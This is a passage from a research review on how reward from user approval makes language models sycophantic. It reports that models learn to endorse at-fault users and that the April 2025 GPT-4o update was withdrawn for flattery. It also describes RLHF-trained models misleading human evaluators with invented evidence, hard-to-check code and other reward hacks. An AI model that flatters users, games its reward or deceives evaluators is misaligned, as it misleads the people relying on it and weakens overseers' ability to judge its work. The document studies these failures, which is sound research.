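where $z$ converts a proportion into the matching position on a standard bell curve. The first row below uses the original model's rates, and the other two show different ways of reaching the same 52% endorsement of at-fault posters.

| | Blameless posters endorsed | At-fault posters endorsed | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
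| Original model | 61% | 34% | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Lower bar | 77% | 52% | 0.69 | −0.39 |
| Worse discrimination | 61% | 52% | 0.23 | −0.16 |

If the model has only lowered its bar for endorsing people, it endorses more of both those who were at fault and those who were not, but separates the two groups as well as before. If it has become worse at telling the groups apart, its endorsements are a much less reliable sign of who was at fault. Testing only at-fault posts cannot distinguish these two cases.

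The trained models followed the pattern in the second row. Raising the share of validation-seekers by 50 percentage points lowered the criterion by 0.46 according to one judge and 0.69 according to the other. Discrimination rose slightly, by 0.12 and 0.06. Applying the first judge's changes to the original model gives endorsement rates of about 79% for blameless posters and 50% for at-fault ones. The researchers had planned a formal test of whether the change in discrimination was negligible. Two of the four versions failed it, but only because discrimination might have improved by more than the test allowed.

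The lower bar for endorsement helps blameless posters, who were more likely to be told, correctly, that they had done nothing wrong. If we count a reply as right when it endorses a blameless poster or withholds endorsement from an at-fault one, the original model is right 63.5% of the time and the model in the second row 62.5%. A single accuracy score would show almost no change, even though the trained model now tells about half of the at-fault posters that they did nothing wrong. Teaching the model to recognise fault would not correct the problem, because it recognises fault as well as it did before training.

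### Other possible causes

Models trained with more validation-seekers showed more endorsement even when the researchers compared models at the same KL divergence from the original model. They made this comparison because models trained with more validation-seekers also diverged further from the original, so heavier training could have caused the effect instead of the users. Without such users, endorsement never changed by more than 3 points, whatever the KL divergence.

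They also replaced the emotion score with a judge model's rating of the whole conversation. The judge couldn't see the user's hidden goal, and its instructions didn't mention agreement. For at-fault posters who asked for honesty, the difference between training with 50% validation-seekers and with none was still 13 points, compared with 17 under the emotion score. But the judge could read the user's responses, and its ratings correlated strongly with the emotion scores (0.76). A satisfied validation-seeker probably made the conversation look successful. A developer who uses an apparently neutral judge to rate conversations could introduce the same preference by accident.

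The result held under twelve wordings of the requests. A third, more lenient judge model also found an increase, but of only about 1 point for every 10-point rise in the share of validation-seekers. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size. The training conversations were in Chinese and the test posts in English, so the model probably had not just memorised phrases that pleased the simulator.

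The training conversations help explain why the model didn't limit its validation to users who wanted it. Users' first messages revealed little about their hidden goals, which could be classified from those messages with only 63% accuracy, compared with 50% by guessing. The model also rarely tried challenging users, so it had few chances to learn that some would have welcomed it. During training, its rate of endorsing users who wanted to reflect on or analyse their situation rose from 71% to 92%.

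### When users state their goal

In another set of runs, Zhang and colleagues told the policy what each user wanted, either in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) or in the user's first message. The share of validation-seekers stayed at 24.6%. As in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the policy now mostly targeted its validation at the users who wanted it. It endorsed at least 96% of posters who stated a validation-seeking goal, whether or not they were at fault. When at-fault posters stated a different goal, it endorsed them less often than the original model did, by 5 to 33 percentage points depending on the run and the judge.

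Stating the user's goal protected most users who didn't want validation, but it did not make the model's endorsement a better guide to who was at fault. When users wanted validation, the community's verdict had almost no effect on whether the model endorsed them. Among users who asked for honesty, endorsement of those at fault still rose about 3.5 points above its original level. In addition, few real users will say that they want to hear they did nothing wrong.

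It is unclear whether the policy needs a meaningful description to tell users apart. When the researchers marked each type of user with an arbitrary tag, the policy did not learn to target users, whereas a favourite colour had been enough in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. But the researchers tried the tag in only one run, in which the policy earned its reward differently than in the others, so the two results may not conflict.

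### Released models and real users

The researchers also compared published models that other teams had trained for empathy with the models they started from. Before looking at the results, they predicted that two of the trained models, RLVER-GRPO and MINT-4B, would endorse more of the posters who were at fault and had asked for honesty. RLVER-GRPO showed an increase of 3 points according to one judge and 6 according to the other. MINT-4B showed no increase according to the first judge and a barely detectable one of 2.6 points according to the second, so the prediction failed for MINT-4B.

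Five of the six models with usable replies endorsed these posters more often than their starting points did, according to both judges. The largest increase was in Kardia-R1, from 30% of posters to 64%. This suggests that the behaviour occurs outside the researchers' own training runs, but it is weak evidence that validation-seeking users caused it. The released models differ from their starting points in training data, reward and algorithm, any of which could be responsible.

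The controlled experiments also have a narrow base of one 7-billion-parameter model and one family of simulated users. A partial repeat with Llama 3.1 8B found increases of 18 to 22 points at a 50% share of validation-seekers, but one Llama run without any validation-seekers also rose by 6 points, so part of that increase had another cause. The training used whole conversations, but the tests used single replies to Reddit posts and measured only endorsement. A reply that sympathised with an at-fault poster and gave no verdict would not count as endorsing, so the experiments leave open whether the same training makes such replies more common.

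Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers report the mix of users in training as they would report a reward function, and suggest adding users who reward being challenged. Some newer training environments already have goals beyond making the user happy. In some of the 2,009 training scenarios in *EIBench* (2026), the simulated user puts pressure on the assistant, which has to stay "firm but warm". The targets are plausible good outcomes for each scene, not the best possible mood. No one has tested whether training on such scenarios would prevent the lower bar.

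For real users, the size of the effect depends on how many want validation and how strongly they reward it. These simulations cannot establish either. In the *Science* study by Cheng and colleagues, endorsement raised people's ratings only modestly on average, which is a rough indication of how strongly users reward it. But that average could include a minority who rewarded endorsement heavily and many others who hardly cared.

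## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI had trained the update partly on ordinary users' ratings, and withdrew it within days because it was too eager to please. The company explained the failure in a short statement on 29 April (*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*) and a fuller one on 2 May. Together, the statements make this the best-documented case of its kind in a released product.

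OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

### What the updated model did

In its first statement, OpenAI called the model's replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". According to its May statement, the model tried to please users not only through flattery but also by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions".

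Users soon posted examples. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Another user pretended to have an eating disorder, described embracing hunger pangs and dizziness, and asked for affirmations celebrating this state. ChatGPT's affirmations included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew", according to Bloomberg, as cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

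Both replies are endorsements. The first answers the question too generously, and the second does what the user asked when it should have questioned the request. "Validating doubts" and "reinforcing negative emotions" sound closer to emotional validation, but OpenAI gave no examples of either and didn't report how often the model left a question unanswered. The incident is therefore much better evidence about endorsement than about replies that offer validation instead of an answer.

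### How the reward changed

In the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its weighted mix of rewards. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things. The company believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It didn't say what the primary signal was or how much weight any signal had.

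An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the total reward is

$$r = (1-w)\,r_{\text{primary}} + w\,r_{\text{users}},$$

where $w$ is the weight on user feedback. The man who shouted at his colleague could get an honest answer, which scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.3 on user feedback, or a validating non-answer, which scores 0.5 and 0.9. The last column of the table applies the earlier formula for ideal training at $\beta = 5$, assuming the base policy writes the two replies equally often.

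| Weight on user feedback | Reward for honest answer | Reward for non-answer | Share of non-answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 18% |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 35% |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 57% |

The primary signal scores the honest answer 0.3 higher throughout, but it counts for less as $w$ grows, and the ranking reverses once $w$ exceeds one third. Two changes that each added 0.2 to $w$ would therefore reverse the ranking together but not individually. This resembles OpenAI's account, in which changes that looked beneficial individually may have made the model more sycophantic when combined. The example simplifies that account, because changes to memory and data need not affect $w$ at all.

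Non-answers also become more common before the ranking reverses. At a weight of 0.2, the honest answer still gets a higher combined reward, but the share of non-answers has nearly doubled. A developer who checked only which reply scored higher would miss this increase.

### Why testing did not stop the release

None of OpenAI's deployment tests tracked sycophancy. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. The company was researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but none of this research was part of the release process.

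OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users try a new version and the company compares their reactions with those of other users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe these tests in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had built many candidate updates, and one they called HH stood out. Four employees said users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

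This result was weak evidence that HH was better for users, because the A/B tests shared a bias with the training signal. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs ratings, and the A/B tests also measured them. If users tend to reward flattery, training makes the model more flattering, which then improves its test results. HH could therefore have won by becoming more pleasing without becoming more helpful.

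OpenAI's expert testers didn't depend on users' approval in this way, and some of them had doubts. The two accounts differ on how specific these doubts were. OpenAI says its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, but some were more worried about tone and style, and some thought the behaviour "felt" slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees told them the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. According to both accounts, OpenAI launched the update because users in the tests had liked it. OpenAI has since called that decision wrong.

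It is less clear why the test users liked a model that so many people complained about within days. The people who complained online may not have been typical users. Flattery may also be pleasant at first but tiresome with repetition, which would fit OpenAI's admission in its first statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The company has not published a breakdown of the test results that would distinguish between these explanations.

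### How well the evidence supports OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI has acknowledged the dates, the added thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, the missing sycophancy test and the decision to overrule the testers, so these facts are well established. Its explanation of the cause is more tentative. The company called it an "early assessment", said the changes "may have" contributed, and thought user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It also said that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

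Hill and Valentino-DeVries are firmer about the cause. They write that OpenAI's teams discovered "the culprit", which was giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked, but they report no test results to support this.

OpenAI could test whether the thumbs signal caused the sycophancy by training the same update again without that signal, but neither of its statements reports such a test. The rollback can't isolate the signal's effect because it reversed all the changes at once. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on the next major model, describes the rollback but doesn't identify which change was responsible.

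Some evidence also suggests that the problem was older than the April update. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complaining that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made its personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these updates included GG, the late-March version that OpenAI restored. If the thumbs signal was new in April, it can't have caused the sycophancy of a model released in March.

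User preferences may still have been responsible, because OpenAI also collected them in other ways. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that researchers showed ChatGPT users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained GPT-4o updates on the users' choices. If so, the thumbs signal may have amplified a tendency the model already had. In its first statement, OpenAI described thumbs feedback as something it ordinarily used in training, but in its second it called the feedback an additional reward signal in this update. OpenAI may previously have used the ratings in some other way, but it doesn't explain the difference in either statement.

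User feedback probably contributed to the April change. The simulated-user experiments show that such feedback can produce this behaviour, and in the *Science* study people gave higher ratings to chatbots that endorsed them. But nobody outside OpenAI can estimate how much of the change came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The incident also fits the definition of reward hacking, if one accepts OpenAI's later judgement of the model. HH did better on users' ratings than the version it replaced, but worse at what the company says it wanted. Published accounts of measurements support the claim about ratings. The claim that HH was otherwise worse rests on complaints and the company's own verdict, because OpenAI had no sycophancy test to run on the two versions before release.

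### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In two statements about the update, OpenAI promised to give long-term user satisfaction more weight, add sycophancy tests to its release process, and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It did not promise in either statement to stop training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, OpenAI still used people's preferences to help train GPT-5's router, which decides which model handles each message.

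When training GPT-5, OpenAI scored the model's replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as part of the reward. On a fixed set of test messages, where lower scores are better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. In early tests on live traffic, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users of the fast model and 75% less common for paying users.

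These are large improvements, but the system card doesn't explain how the graders defined sycophancy, or whether the same grader supplied both the training signal and the test scores. If one grader did both, the test could share the training signal's bias, as the A/B tests did in April. A reply that sympathises without answering the question might also score well, since it needn't agree with anything false. The measurements therefore can't show whether such replies became rarer.

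OpenAI also changed how it wants the model to handle personal decisions. In another post, it says that ChatGPT should help users think through high-stakes choices by asking questions and weighing pros and cons. By this standard, withholding a verdict isn't always a failure. The man who shouted at his colleague could still benefit if the model asked what he might lose by apologizing. A reply that validated him without answering wouldn't include that question.

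In October 2025 OpenAI reported test results on emotional reliance, which it defines as unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. Language models graded whether GPT-5's replies in difficult conversations complied with OpenAI's policy on such reliance. The compliance score rose from 0.507 for the August version to 0.976 for the October version. OpenAI warns that the error rates in these tests don't represent ordinary traffic. The policy concerns attachment to the chatbot, so an evasive reply could pass if it didn't encourage dependence.

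Many users disliked GPT-5, the less validating model. Some told OpenAI that it was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o in August, then restored it for paying subscribers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and circulated a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when 0.1% of users still chose it each day, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). A developer that penalises validation may therefore lose some of the approval and repeat use that had made HH look like the best candidate.

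Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for records on subjects that included sycophancy and user retention. Those records might eventually show whether the company ever tested the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal in isolation.

Independent tests also suggest that newer models reinforce delusions and mania less often. In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published an evaluation of 77 model variants using simulated users in mental health crises. GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of these conversations, compared with roughly 2% to 36% for the newest models. Transluce could test the older models only through developer interfaces, and these models may have behaved differently in the consumer apps. Still, the similar rates for the three companies'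 older models suggest that one change to OpenAI's reward can't explain the whole problem.

A newer test comes closer to measuring whether a sympathetic reply also helps. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) presents a benchmark that includes everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* reports that it contains 1,215 synthetic conversations, 53.5% of them non-acute. For each conversation, two specialists independently wrote grading criteria and a third reviewed them. Graders can award or deduct up to 10 points per criterion, and the criteria cover practical guidance and reality-checking as well as empathy. A reply that offered only validation would therefore miss points wherever the criteria called for guidance.

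OpenAI found that its models had improved but still had trouble asking for the right context. Diario TI cautions that the scores are not an independent clinical validation, because OpenAI designed the benchmark, chose its own GPT-5.6 Sol as the grader and published the results itself.

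## Other ways models have exploited preference-based rewards

Long before chat assistants, models earned reward without doing what their developers wanted. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) gives the examples of a boat in a video game that circled and repeatedly hit the same target, and a summariser that raised its automatic score by writing barely readable text. Anyone who looked at the results could see these failures. Failures are harder to see when the reward comes from people's choices, because the people checking the results may have the same blind spots as the raters. The paper also describes a model that was trained on upvotes from the question-and-answer site StackExchange and learned to write longer but worse replies.

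Researchers have studied several such exploits more closely than they have studied validation, often on questions with known answers.

### Features that reward models overvalue

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* examines five features of a reply: length, list-like structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. Ordinary replies differ in many ways, so a long reply may be preferred because it contains more advice rather than because of its length. To isolate one feature, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite a reply to exaggerate that feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so any side effects of rewriting should appear in both.

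Four reward models scored the pairs. For 100 pairs per feature, three people also chose between the two versions, and their majority vote counted as the human preference. The table shows how often the reward models and the human majority each preferred the exaggerated version (the skew), and how often the models disagreed with the majority (the miscalibration).

| Feature | Skew, reward models | Skew, people | Miscalibration |
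|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same | 12.6% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | under 44% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much lower | over 50% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | over 50% |
| Sycophancy | slightly below people | about 50% | 40.6% |

The limit for length follows from the average miscalibration of 39.4%. Unlike reward models, people could also declare a tie, but ties and split votes affected at most 15 of the 100 pairs for any feature.

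People and reward models both preferred structured responses. Their preferences differed most on length, vagueness and jargon. The reward models preferred the jargon version slightly less than half the time, but people chose it much less often. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

The training data may partly explain why the reward models favor jargon. In a sample of 2,500 pairs used to train them, when only one reply contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time. When the experiment varied only the jargon, people chose the reply with jargon in only about a fifth of pairs. In ordinary replies, jargon probably accompanies something that raters value, such as expertise, so the reward model learns to reward the jargon too.

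A reward model can therefore overweight a feature that raters only slightly prefer, or reward one that they don't prefer at all. This could matter for validation, since preferred replies to personal questions contained it only slightly more often than rejected ones. The overall tone of a reply seems to matter even less to raters. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) found that, in the hh-rlhf data, raters' choices had a correlation of only 0.017 with positive sentiment and −0.007 with politeness. A reward model trained on those choices could still give tone more weight than the raters did.

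General-purpose language models acting as judges favored sycophancy more than people did, but the reward models did not. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the sycophantic version in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. This is a concern for models such as OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers used language models to choose many of the preferred replies. Training on those choices could make a model more sycophantic than training on human choices would.

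The 40.6% miscalibration for sycophancy is hard to interpret because the human raters also disagreed with one another. The paper's agreement score counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. The raters averaged 0.74, and three people tossing coins would average 0.75, so a reward model could hardly be expected to predict the raters' majority vote.

The sycophancy test is also closer to endorsement than to emotional validation. The questions stated opinions, such as that modern art is lazy, and GPT-4o made the replies more agreeable by validating the user's perspective and mirroring their language. Both versions of a reply were supposed to keep its answer.

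The vagueness test is a better parallel to replies that validate the user without answering. A vague reply touches on many aspects of a question without committing to anything specific, and the researchers suggest that raters penalise such statements less because they are harder to prove wrong. A reply that offers only sympathy is also hard to prove wrong. But the test's questions were about research on language processing, and the human judges were three of the paper's authors, so the result may not carry over to personal advice.

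### Errors in recent reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested one older reward model and four recent ones that perform well on a standard benchmark. They mostly used questions with right answers, so they could show when a model rewarded style over correctness.

To test the effect of length, Fein and colleagues compared wrong answers to school mathematics problems with correct answers that were either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). The older model preferred the correct answer 49.5% of the time when it was concise and 83.7% when it was padded, so it seems to have been rewarding the padding. The newer models showed the opposite bias. One from the Allen Institute for AI preferred the correct answer 81.2% of the time when it was concise but only 56.2% when it was padded. The newer models' developers had selected training data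 to remove the preference for long replies, and the researchers conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

All five models also penalised expressions of uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer made them score it above a wrong one less often, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On a multiple-choice version of the mathematics problems, one of the newer models scored the hedged correct answer above an unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

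If this penalty extends to personal advice, it would put honest answers at a disadvantage. Nobody can be sure how the man's colleague would take an apology, and a careful adviser would admit that. A reply that only calls his feelings understandable would avoid the penalty, because it makes no prediction that needs a hedge.

To measure sycophancy, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions that a reward model answered correctly without help, then added a suggested answer to the user's message. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models favoured it 24% to 63% of the time. The Allen Institute model favoured correct suggestions 99.6% of the time and wrong ones 58%. The older model followed wrong suggestions slightly more often than correct ones. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* varied how agreeable a reply sounded, whereas this study tested whether a reward model would give up a correct answer,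 so their sycophancy findings don't conflict.

The remaining two biases have less to do with validation. All five reward models were more accurate when the correct option appeared in certain positions in a list. The newer ones generally favoured the first option over the last, while the older one strongly favoured the last.

The reward models also responded to the writing style of particular language models. The researchers measured how much more probable each of 4,800 replies was under one language model than under a panel of others, then compared this with the reply's reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1, but for some language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4 in magnitude, positive or negative. A reward model could therefore favour stock phrases of sympathy simply because they are typical of a style it rewards, though the study didn't look at sympathy.

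A simple correction reduced the effects of length, hedging and, in some models, answer order, but was less effective for agreement and style. These experiments measured which features the reward models favour and did not test whether a policy trained on them would learn to exploit those preferences.

### Wrong answers that convince people

Wen and colleagues trained policies on two tasks and asked people to judge the results. In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. One version of the reward model was trained on Chatbot Arena votes, and another on people's judgements of earlier arguments. In the second task, the model wrote programs and earned reward if they passed the two simplest available tests. The researchers chose this reward because their evaluators tended to check programs with a few simple tests of their own.

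The evaluators had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program, and earned more for correct judgements. The last column covers cases where the model was wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
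| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. With the second reward, evaluators did worse than they would have by guessing.

The question-answering models learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to build consistent arguments on false claims or subtle causal errors. The programs that models wrote were harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for. Sharma and colleagues had prompted a model to argue for misconceptions, but the models that Wen and colleagues studied became more misleading through ordinary training, without any such instruction.

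The time limits probably made the effect larger. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, more than most people can read in three minutes, and the evaluators were wrong over 40% of the time even before RLHF. They had little besides the model's argument to base their judgement on. The programming result is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because evaluators could run the code and started with a lower error rate, though the reward in that experiment only imitated human judgement.

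These experiments show that an exploit of a reward model can also work on the people whose preferences it was trained to predict. Emotional validation could plausibly do the same, because a sympathetic reply can please a reader without convincing them of anything false. Wen and colleagues could prove that approval had separated from quality because every question had a known answer and every program had a full set of tests, but there is no comparable check for questions about personal conflicts.

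### Rewards for sounding human or empathetic

Developers of companion chatbots have a reason to reward warmth directly. *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company NatureSelect trained such a chatbot with one reward for sounding human and another for empathy, and how early versions of both rewards went wrong.

For the human-sounding reward, the team first used a general-purpose language model to judge whether a person could have written each reply. The reward kept rising while the policy produced strange text that the judge wrongly accepted. The team saved these outputs as a difficult test and trained two judges of its own, one given only the reply and the other also given the conversation.

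The judge that wasn't given the conversation classified 90.8% of ordinary examples and 90.6% of difficult ones correctly, compared with 89.5% and 31.3% for the judge that was. But when the team used the first judge as a reward, the policy produced natural-sounding phrases at the expense of logical consistency. That judge couldn't penalise replies that didn't fit the conversation, so the team used the judge that was given it.

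An ordinary reward model receives the user's question, but it can recognise sympathy from the response alone. "It's understandable that you feel awful" sounds considerate after almost any unhappy message, so a reward for such phrases could fail in much the same way.

The team's conventional reward model for empathy failed differently. Within a few steps of training, the policy learned to write replies of the maximum length, regardless of their quality. The reward model had been trained on pairs of replies that Gemini 2.5 Pro had largely written and human annotators had checked, and it picked the better reply in 98% of test pairs. A judge that wrote out its reasoning before comparing two replies scored 93.3%.

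The preferred replies in the data were usually longer, and the team found that the longer replies often were better. The preferences were reasonable, but the reward model had learned to give length too much weight. Comparing each reply with a good reference answer delayed the sudden rise in length from about 3,000 to about 4,000 training samples but did not prevent it. The judge that wrote out its reasoning did not produce this rise.

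These are a company's accounts of its own training runs, and they include no measured rate for the consistency problem. They still offer two lessons for validation. High accuracy on test pairs did not predict which reward would keep working during training, and a reward meant to encourage empathy ended up encouraging length. A developer who sees empathy scores rise therefore can't assume that the replies have become more empathetic, let alone more helpful.

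### The Llama 4 variant on LMArena

In April 2025, a dispute arose over an experimental variant of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had entered on LMArena, the site behind Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the variant was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta called it a chat-optimised version, and heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the site had not specifically forbidden customised models.

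LMArena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons with users' votes. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the model's replies were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, and often used emoticons. According to AINews, when LMArena scored the unmodified public version, it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

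LMArena's statement shows that Meta tuned the variant to people's preferences, and the published comparisons show what its replies looked like. Neither shows that the replies were worse for users, so the case doesn't meet the definition of reward hacking. It is also unclear which features won votes. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, people usually rejected extra length when it added nothing but liked structure, so formatting is a more likely reason than length. These accounts don't concern emotional validation, and the case is mainly a warning against treating a high popularity ranking as proof of better answers.

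### How validation compares

The exploits differ in how much they require of the model and in how people would react if they understood what had happened. Few of the entries below are based on direct measurement, and those for validation are mostly inferred.

| Exploit | Cost to the model | Would raters reject it on reflection? | Does it displace substance? | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
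| Padding | Very low | Usually | It mostly buries it | Count words |
| Jargon | Low | Usually | It makes it harder to follow | Compare with a plain version |
| Vagueness | Low | Usually | Yes | Look for specific claims |
| Unwarranted confidence | Very low | Yes, if the answer proves wrong | It removes a warning | Compare confidence with accuracy |
| Convincing wrong answer | High | Yes, once they know the truth | Yes | Use an answer key |
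| Human-sounding but inconsistent reply | Low | Yes, after reading the conversation | Often | Read the reply in context |
| Endorsement of someone at fault | Low | Often, but perhaps not the person at fault | It replaces criticism | Compare with an independent verdict |
| Validation instead of an answer | Very low | Some would, but others wanted comfort | Yes | Check whether it answers the question |

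Validation is about as easy to produce as padding, but a fifth sentence of sympathy probably adds little to the first two, whereas a policy can keep padding a reply until it reaches the maximum length. Padding can therefore spread to every kind of reply, while validation should replace the answer mainly when an honest answer would be unwelcome.

Responses that validate the user without answering are also harder to detect automatically than padding, because counting sympathetic phrases or false claims won't distinguish them from responses that validate and answer. Only the last check in the table makes this distinction, and it requires someone to decide what would count as an answer for that user.

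The largest difference between validation and most of the other exploits is that raters may still prefer validation after reflection. Most of the others give raters a false impression of quality. A long reply looks thorough and a fabricated quotation looks like evidence, so raters who learn the truth have a reason to change their choice. But validation can make a reader feel better without misleading him. The man who shouted at his colleague might notice that the reply never mentioned an apology and still prefer it, because it helped him feel better that evening.

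Users sometimes need comfort, so the right amount of validation varies. Invented evidence never helps a user, so a developer can penalise it wherever it appears. But a penalty on every sympathetic sentence would also lower the score of an answer that comforts a man and tells him to apologise. Such corrections can easily go too far, as they have in some newer reward models that give correct answers lower scores for being long.

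## How to detect and correct rewarded validation

To penalise validating non-answers without also penalising considerate answers, a developer needs an automatic way to tell the two apart. *ELEPHANT*, the benchmark that researchers have used most often to measure social sycophancy in advice, does not make this distinction, and its successors partly share this problem.

### What ELEPHANT's scores record

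Cheng and colleagues have GPT-4o label each reply for validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing. For each trait, a model's score on a set of prompts $P$ is its average difference from human replies to the same prompts:

$$S = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big(s_{\text{model}}(p) - s_{\text{human}}(p)\big)$$

Here $s$ is 1 if the reply has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. On general advice questions, the models scored 50 points above people for validation, 63 for indirectness (84% against 21%) and 28 for framing (88% against 60%). A score of zero means that a model's replies have the trait as often as people's do, though not necessarily on the same questions. For example, a model that comforted only people who were at fault could score zero if human advisers comforted equally often but only when the person was blameless.

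GPT-4o is fairly good at recognising the traits. Three expert annotators labelled 150 examples of each, and GPT-4o matched their majority verdict at least 83% of the time. Other judge models can be much less reliable. Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) applied the same rubric to relationship advice in *Sweet Talkers* and compared the judges' labels with their own. Gemini 3 Flash overstated how often replies accepted the user's framing by up to 50 percentage points. Claude 3 Haiku was better on framing but overstated validation by 21 to 65 points. If a developer used these labels as a training penalty, the choice of judge would change what the model was trained to avoid.

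*ELEPHANT* also tests moral judgment, using 1,591 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged blameless. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o retell each story from the wrongdoer's side. The model being tested gives a one-word verdict on each version, and its score is the share of pairs in which it clears both people. The average was 48%. This test doesn't depend on the community's moral standards, because a model with any consistent standard should side with only one of the two. But the test requires a verdict, so it can't show whether a model would otherwise validate the user without giving one.

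The researchers apply the same two-sided check to validation and count a model as sycophantic if it validates both people. This use of the check is harder to defend, because the man who shouted and the colleague he shouted at may both be upset for understandable reasons, and a model can tell each of them so without contradicting itself.

### Where the validation score fails

*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* shows that developers who track training only with the validation label can miss a problem. In the models trained with validation-seeking users, endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 6 to 25 points, while *ELEPHANT*'s validation rate on the same replies changed by between −8.4 and +1.8 points.

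The scorer labeled as validating 73% to 92% of the warm replies that also named the poster's fault, so it can miss a model's shift from "I can see why you were upset, but you shouldn't have shouted" to "I can see why you were upset, and you did nothing wrong". Both replies get the same label because both validate the user's feelings, which fits the scorer's definition. But a penalty based on that label would punish the honest reply as much as the endorsing one.

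Other benchmarks also failed to detect the change. On a test of factual sycophancy, the trained Qwen models stayed within about 4 points of the original. On EQ-Bench 3, a test of emotional intelligence, the original model scored 50.3 and the trained models scored between 48 and 58. Their scores did not consistently rise or fall with the share of validation-seekers in their training.

### Scoring warmth separately

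*FIGS* tests models in 500 scenarios. In each, a simulated user and the model exchange ten messages, five each, and the user pushes for a particular answer or shares something that calls for acknowledgement. Each conversation receives two scores. The sycophancy score measures whether the model's judgements follow the evidence. The "calibrated validation" score measures whether the model acknowledges what the user shared, represents it accurately and leaves personal decisions to the user.

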